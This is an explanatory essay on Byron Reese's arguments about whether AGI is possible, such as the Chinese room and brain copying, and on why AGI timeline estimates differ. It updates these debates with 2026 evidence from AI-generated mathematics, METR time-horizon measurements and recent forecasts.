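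If training counts as evolution, Reese's exception covers the main way companies build AI today, and the lack of a theory does not stop them. If it counts as engineering, people have already engineered systems that translate, write programs and work out the rules of unfamiliar games without the understanding he thought necessary. Either way, the missing theory is not a separate reason to think that machine learning will fall short of AGI, so Reese has to rely on his claim about transfer learning.

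## Whether AGI is possible at all, and why estimates of its date differ

*The Case For and Against AGI* (Reese, 2018), an excerpt from *The Fourth Age*, treats whether AGI is possible as an open question and argues each side in turn.

### Copying a brain

The argument that AGI is possible assumes that the brain is a machine. If everything in the universe obeys the laws of physics, then so does whatever makes people intelligent, and people can eventually build something that does the same. Reese illustrates this with a thought experiment in which engineers make a mechanical neuron that works exactly like a living one, then make mechanical versions of all the other parts of the brain. With a powerful enough scanner, they could copy a person's brain down to the atom. Believers in AGI, as Reese presents their argument, see no way to deny that the copy would have that person's intelligence.

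This argument is good evidence that physics permits an AGI, provided the brain is a machine, but weaker evidence that people will build one. Physics also permits things people may never build, such as a second Moon. A brain is a more promising project because it weighs only about 1.5 kilograms and one develops in every normal pregnancy. Most of the difficulty is in making a copy that "worked exactly like a living one", which nobody has done even for a worm with 302 neurons.

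The argument also concerns a copy of a brain, which is different from a computer running a program. Stephen Hawking, whom Reese quotes, went further, saying that there is "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve. Those who argue that AGI is impossible mainly dispute this claim.

### The Chinese room

According to this side of the argument, a computer can only manipulate abstract symbols in its memory, and those symbols mean nothing to it. Reese's first example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychologist. If a user typed "I am sad", ELIZA would ask what had made them sad. People confided their deepest feelings to ELIZA even though they knew it was a program, and Weizenbaum turned against it. He said that when a computer prints "I understand", it is lying, because there is no "I" and no understanding.

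In 1980, John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese room to argue that computers don't understand anything. In Reese's version, a man called the Librarian, who knows no Chinese, sits in a sealed room with thousands of books. Someone outside slides a question in Chinese under the door. The Librarian looks up the first symbol in one book, which directs him to another book for the second symbol, and so on until the last book tells him which symbols to copy out as a reply. The person outside finds the reply brilliant, but the Librarian doesn't know what it was about. Searle concluded that a computer understands nothing either, because it also just follows rules.

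The usual objection, known as the systems reply, is that the Librarian is only one part of the room and that the whole system understands Chinese. Reese answers that the Librarian could memorise every book and work as fast as anyone could write. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

Defenders of the systems reply have a response that Reese leaves out. The man would write good instructions if asked in Chinese how to mend a doorbell, but he would have no idea what he had just written if asked in English. Searle would take this as proof that nothing in the man understands Chinese. The example also fits his opponents' view that the man's head now contains two systems, one of which understands the Chinese instructions but cannot share that understanding with the other.

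The story also makes the books sound simpler than they could be. Chinese has about 3,000 characters in common use, so there are more than 10^69 possible strings of 20 characters. Even if only one string in a billion billion were a sensible question, there would be more questions than atoms in the Earth. Thousands of books could not list the answers, so they would need general rules that capture how doorbells, dishwater and everything else behave. This doesn't prove that the room understands anything, but such books are hard to dismiss as "just a party trick", the phrase Reese uses when he sums up the sceptics' case.

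Reese considers what he calls the "quacks like a duck" argument the most relevant objection. On this view, if the room gives good answers in Chinese, it understands Chinese, and nothing further needs explaining. He traces the argument to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Someone who shares Searle's intuition will reply that this changes the meaning of "understand", and the two sides usually get no further.

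### The "juice" and three questions

In his ChangeThis essay, Reese adds an idea from the Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks biologists are missing something big about living things, which he calls "the juice". A robot trapped in a box works methodically through a series of steps to get out, while a trapped animal desperately wants to be free. Brooks is convinced that the juice is purely mechanical, and he rejects the idea that computers will always lack it. If he is right, engineers could in principle supply it.

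Reese then invites readers to answer three questions with yes or no:

- Does the Chinese room think?
- Does the room or the Librarian understand Chinese?
- Could a machine get the juice, whatever you take it to be? (Readers who don't believe in the juice count this as a yes.)

Reese writes that the more of his three questions a reader answers yes to, the more likely it is that people will build an AGI, and that most of his podcast guests would say yes to all three. But the number of yes answers measures how likely the reader is to believe in AGI, and it does so imperfectly. Searle, for example, would have answered no to the first two questions, yet he thought that brains were machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think. He objected to the idea that running a program is enough for thought.

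### From "no understanding" to "no AGI"

Reese defines AGI by its versatility, which is a matter of what it can do. So by his definition, the possibility of AGI doesn't depend on understanding, although he writes that the whole question "hinges on this point of understanding". Searle assumes from the start that the room can answer any question brilliantly. If he is right that it does so without understanding, his argument can't also show that a program will never answer questions that well.

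In the excerpt from his book about joining up narrow AIs, Reese similarly describes a machine that is not conscious, cannot experience the world and cannot suffer, and he still calls it an AGI. Consciousness and understanding may be different things, but if a machine with no experiences can qualify, it is hard to see why one that attaches no meaning to its symbols should be ruled out.

The sceptic must also assume that nothing can be as versatile as a person unless it understands. Reese comes close to this when he writes that it is hard to imagine true intelligence without any understanding. This was a sensible suspicion in 2018, when chatbots failed the question about the nickel and the sun. But it is a prediction about behaviour, so tests of behaviour can count for or against it. As machines do more, either this assumption or the claim that machines understand nothing looks weaker.

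In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a different argument that AGI is impossible. They argue that human intelligence depends on the brain and body as a complex system, whose behaviour keeps changing with its surroundings and history. In their view, mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to reproduce what they do, and a computer can run only what mathematics can express, so no computer will match human intelligence. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied that this shows at most that the task is impractical with present mathematics, not that it is logically impossible, and that an AGI may not need a perfect model anyway. His second point is stronger, because a language model writes good French without containing a model of any French speaker's brain.

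### Films and podcast guests

Reese suspects that most people who find AGI plausible got the idea from films and television. In Gigaom's *AI Minute* of March 7, he mentioned *Westworld*, *Ex Machina* and *Her*, and said that treating them as evidence is a fallacy called "generalizing from fictional evidence". Viewers have seen human-like robots so often that building one seems reasonable, though human actors play the robots. When he looked at actual systems, he saw nothing that resembled the ones on screen.

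Reese explains the disagreement over whether AGI is possible as a clash of beliefs about what people are. He estimates that only about a fifth of general audiences think people are machines, so by his account most of the public should doubt that AGI is possible. Yet he said in the same talk that people's intuitive answer seems to be yes. Films may explain the difference. They don't explain the views of his podcast guests, who mostly argue that AGI is possible because the brain is a machine, and AGI could still be possible even if the public believes in it because of films.

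In the book excerpt, Reese could recall only six or seven of about seventy guests who believed AGI was impossible. But he told Wiltz that most of his guests did not expect existing techniques to produce it, so many must have expected AGI to require new methods. Their opinions support his doubts about the machine learning of 2018 but lend little support to his later view that AGI is impossible.

### From five years to 500

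Reese often said that estimates of when AGI will arrive run from five years to 500, a range he said was not "all that helpful". He added no date of his own, but he leaned towards the distant end. In December 2018 he wrote that AGI "almost seems to be moving farther away", and in Gigaom's *AI Minute* of May 10 he described AI as being at a "rudimentary level".

Reese put the range of estimates to Yoshua Bengio in the first episode of Voices in AI, in 2017. Bengio had just said that people would "certainly" build an AGI as versatile as a human, but he refused to give a date and told Reese that he shouldn't be asking. He compared researchers to climbers who can't see whether a higher mountain stands behind the one they are climbing. He said AGI might come in ten years if step-by-step improvements to existing ideas were enough and there was enough computing power. But he said an unforeseen obstacle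 could hold researchers up for a hundred years.

Bengio's answer shows that a well-informed person can be sure AGI is possible and still be very unsure when it will be built. Most of the range in estimates may reflect this kind of uncertainty rather than disagreement between camps. The shortest estimates, five years from 2018, have already proved wrong, because nobody had built an AI as versatile as a person by 2023.

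### Five reasons for the disagreement

Reese offered a fuller explanation in February 2018, in five talks on consecutive days. Each opened with the remark that people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to see it as a threat. He gave these reasons:

1. **How close an "unsupervised learner" is.** In Gigaom's *AI Minute* of February 23, Reese described a system that someone could plug into the internet and leave to make sense of the data without human help. It would not be limited by how fast people could teach it.
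2. **Probably the pace of progress.** Only a one-line description of the February 24 talk is available, and Gigaom gives its subject as "the advancement of artificial intelligence".
3. **How hard intelligence is.** The February 25 talk, in Gigaom's *AI Minute*, contrasted a few simple laws with a large collection of tricks.
4. **How mysterious human abilities are.** On February 26, in Gigaom's *AI Minute*, Reese said that one camp sees people as fairly straightforward computational devices, while the other thinks nobody understands how abilities such as creativity work.
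5. **Whether AI is already on the path.** According to Gigaom's *AI Minute* of February 27, some expect narrow AI to get "a little better" many times over until one day it is general. Others think nobody has begun to work out how to build a general intelligence.

Two people who are sure that the brain is a machine can still disagree about all five. Evidence has since appeared on most of them.

GPT-3 soon came close to the unsupervised learner Reese described, though people still selected the text it learned from. Later models also needed a more active kind of training. Rob Wiblin explains in his podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, that developers have a model attempt many problems, check the results automatically, and reinforce whatever worked. This again removes the human teacher, but only where a computer can check the results. It works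 very well for code and much less well for deciding which research project is worth a year of work.

### Creativity and new mathematics

Reese tied the date of AGI to the nature of human creativity. In Gigaom's *AI Minute* of March 5, he asked whether human creativity is just extrapolation from past experience. If it is, he said, AGI is something "we're on the verge of creating" as AI advances.

Mathematics is a good place to look for an answer, because nobody can solve an open problem by finding the solution in old data. On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the shortest cable layout that joins a group of towns. The new method takes time in proportion to the size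 of the network and uses no random choices. Earlier methods were either slightly slower or relied on chance, and researchers had been trying for decades to avoid both drawbacks. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

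This could be called recombination of known methods, as could much of human mathematics. An earlier result is harder to describe that way. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career. In text messages that her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without an AI's help.

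Reese's sceptics were right that nobody fully understands how people create, but if they thought this would keep machines from creating, they were wrong, at least in mathematics. The mathematical results are weaker evidence about creativity in fields where no proof checker can separate good ideas from bad ones. Reese also expected an AGI to have social and emotional intelligence, and he quoted the historian Jacques Barzun's test, that we would know it had arrived "when a computer makes an ironic answer".

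### Measuring the path

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure whether gradual improvement is leading towards long, independent work. Its testers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours about 22 months later.

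The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A 27-hour horizon may not equal 27 hours of work in an ordinary job. Wiblin points out that METR's human testers are new to each piece of software, and an employee who knew it well might finish in a tenth of the time. The horizon also requires a model to succeed only half the time, which is a low standard. By METR's rule of thumb, a model always succeeds on about a third of tasks of this length, sometimes succeeds on another third, and never succeeds on the rest, even with more attempts.

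Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Models also did badly on METR's tests of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

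The evidence so far favors the people who told Reese that narrow AI was already on the path to AGI, since steady improvement has produced much more general systems. There may still be a further obstacle, Bengio's "second mountain", and if so, it is probably in work that is hard to check.

### Forecasts in 2026

Some forecasters now expect the decisive steps within about a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on November 10 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They roughly mean an AI that a company would rather rely on by itself than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. They also called for a pause in frontier development, which fits Reese's remark that people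 who expect AGI soon tend to be worried about it.

Their forecast had moved a long way in under three months. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The evidence is difficult for outsiders to assess because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

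Some forecasters still expect a long wait, but the long forecasts with definite dates are older. In an early 2025 podcast from the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil expected transformative AI to take 30 to 35 years or more, according to the AI-generated *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He thought the ability to act independently over long periods might be much harder to build than specialised intelligence, which is close to what Reese's sceptics said about the path from narrow AI. The forum essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* rests partly on models' poor results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best models have since largely solved these puzzles, so the essay's prediction now needs better support, though it could still come true.

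These forecasters are also not all predicting the same thing, a reason for disagreement that Reese did not give in his talks. Lifland and his colleagues are predicting when an AI will be able to do research or office work. Erdil was predicting when AI would have a large effect on the economy, which could come years after the technology. Reese's own examples of AGI, C-3PO and Commander Data, also have bodies, and an AI that could do every office job might still be unable to do physical tasks such as cooking.
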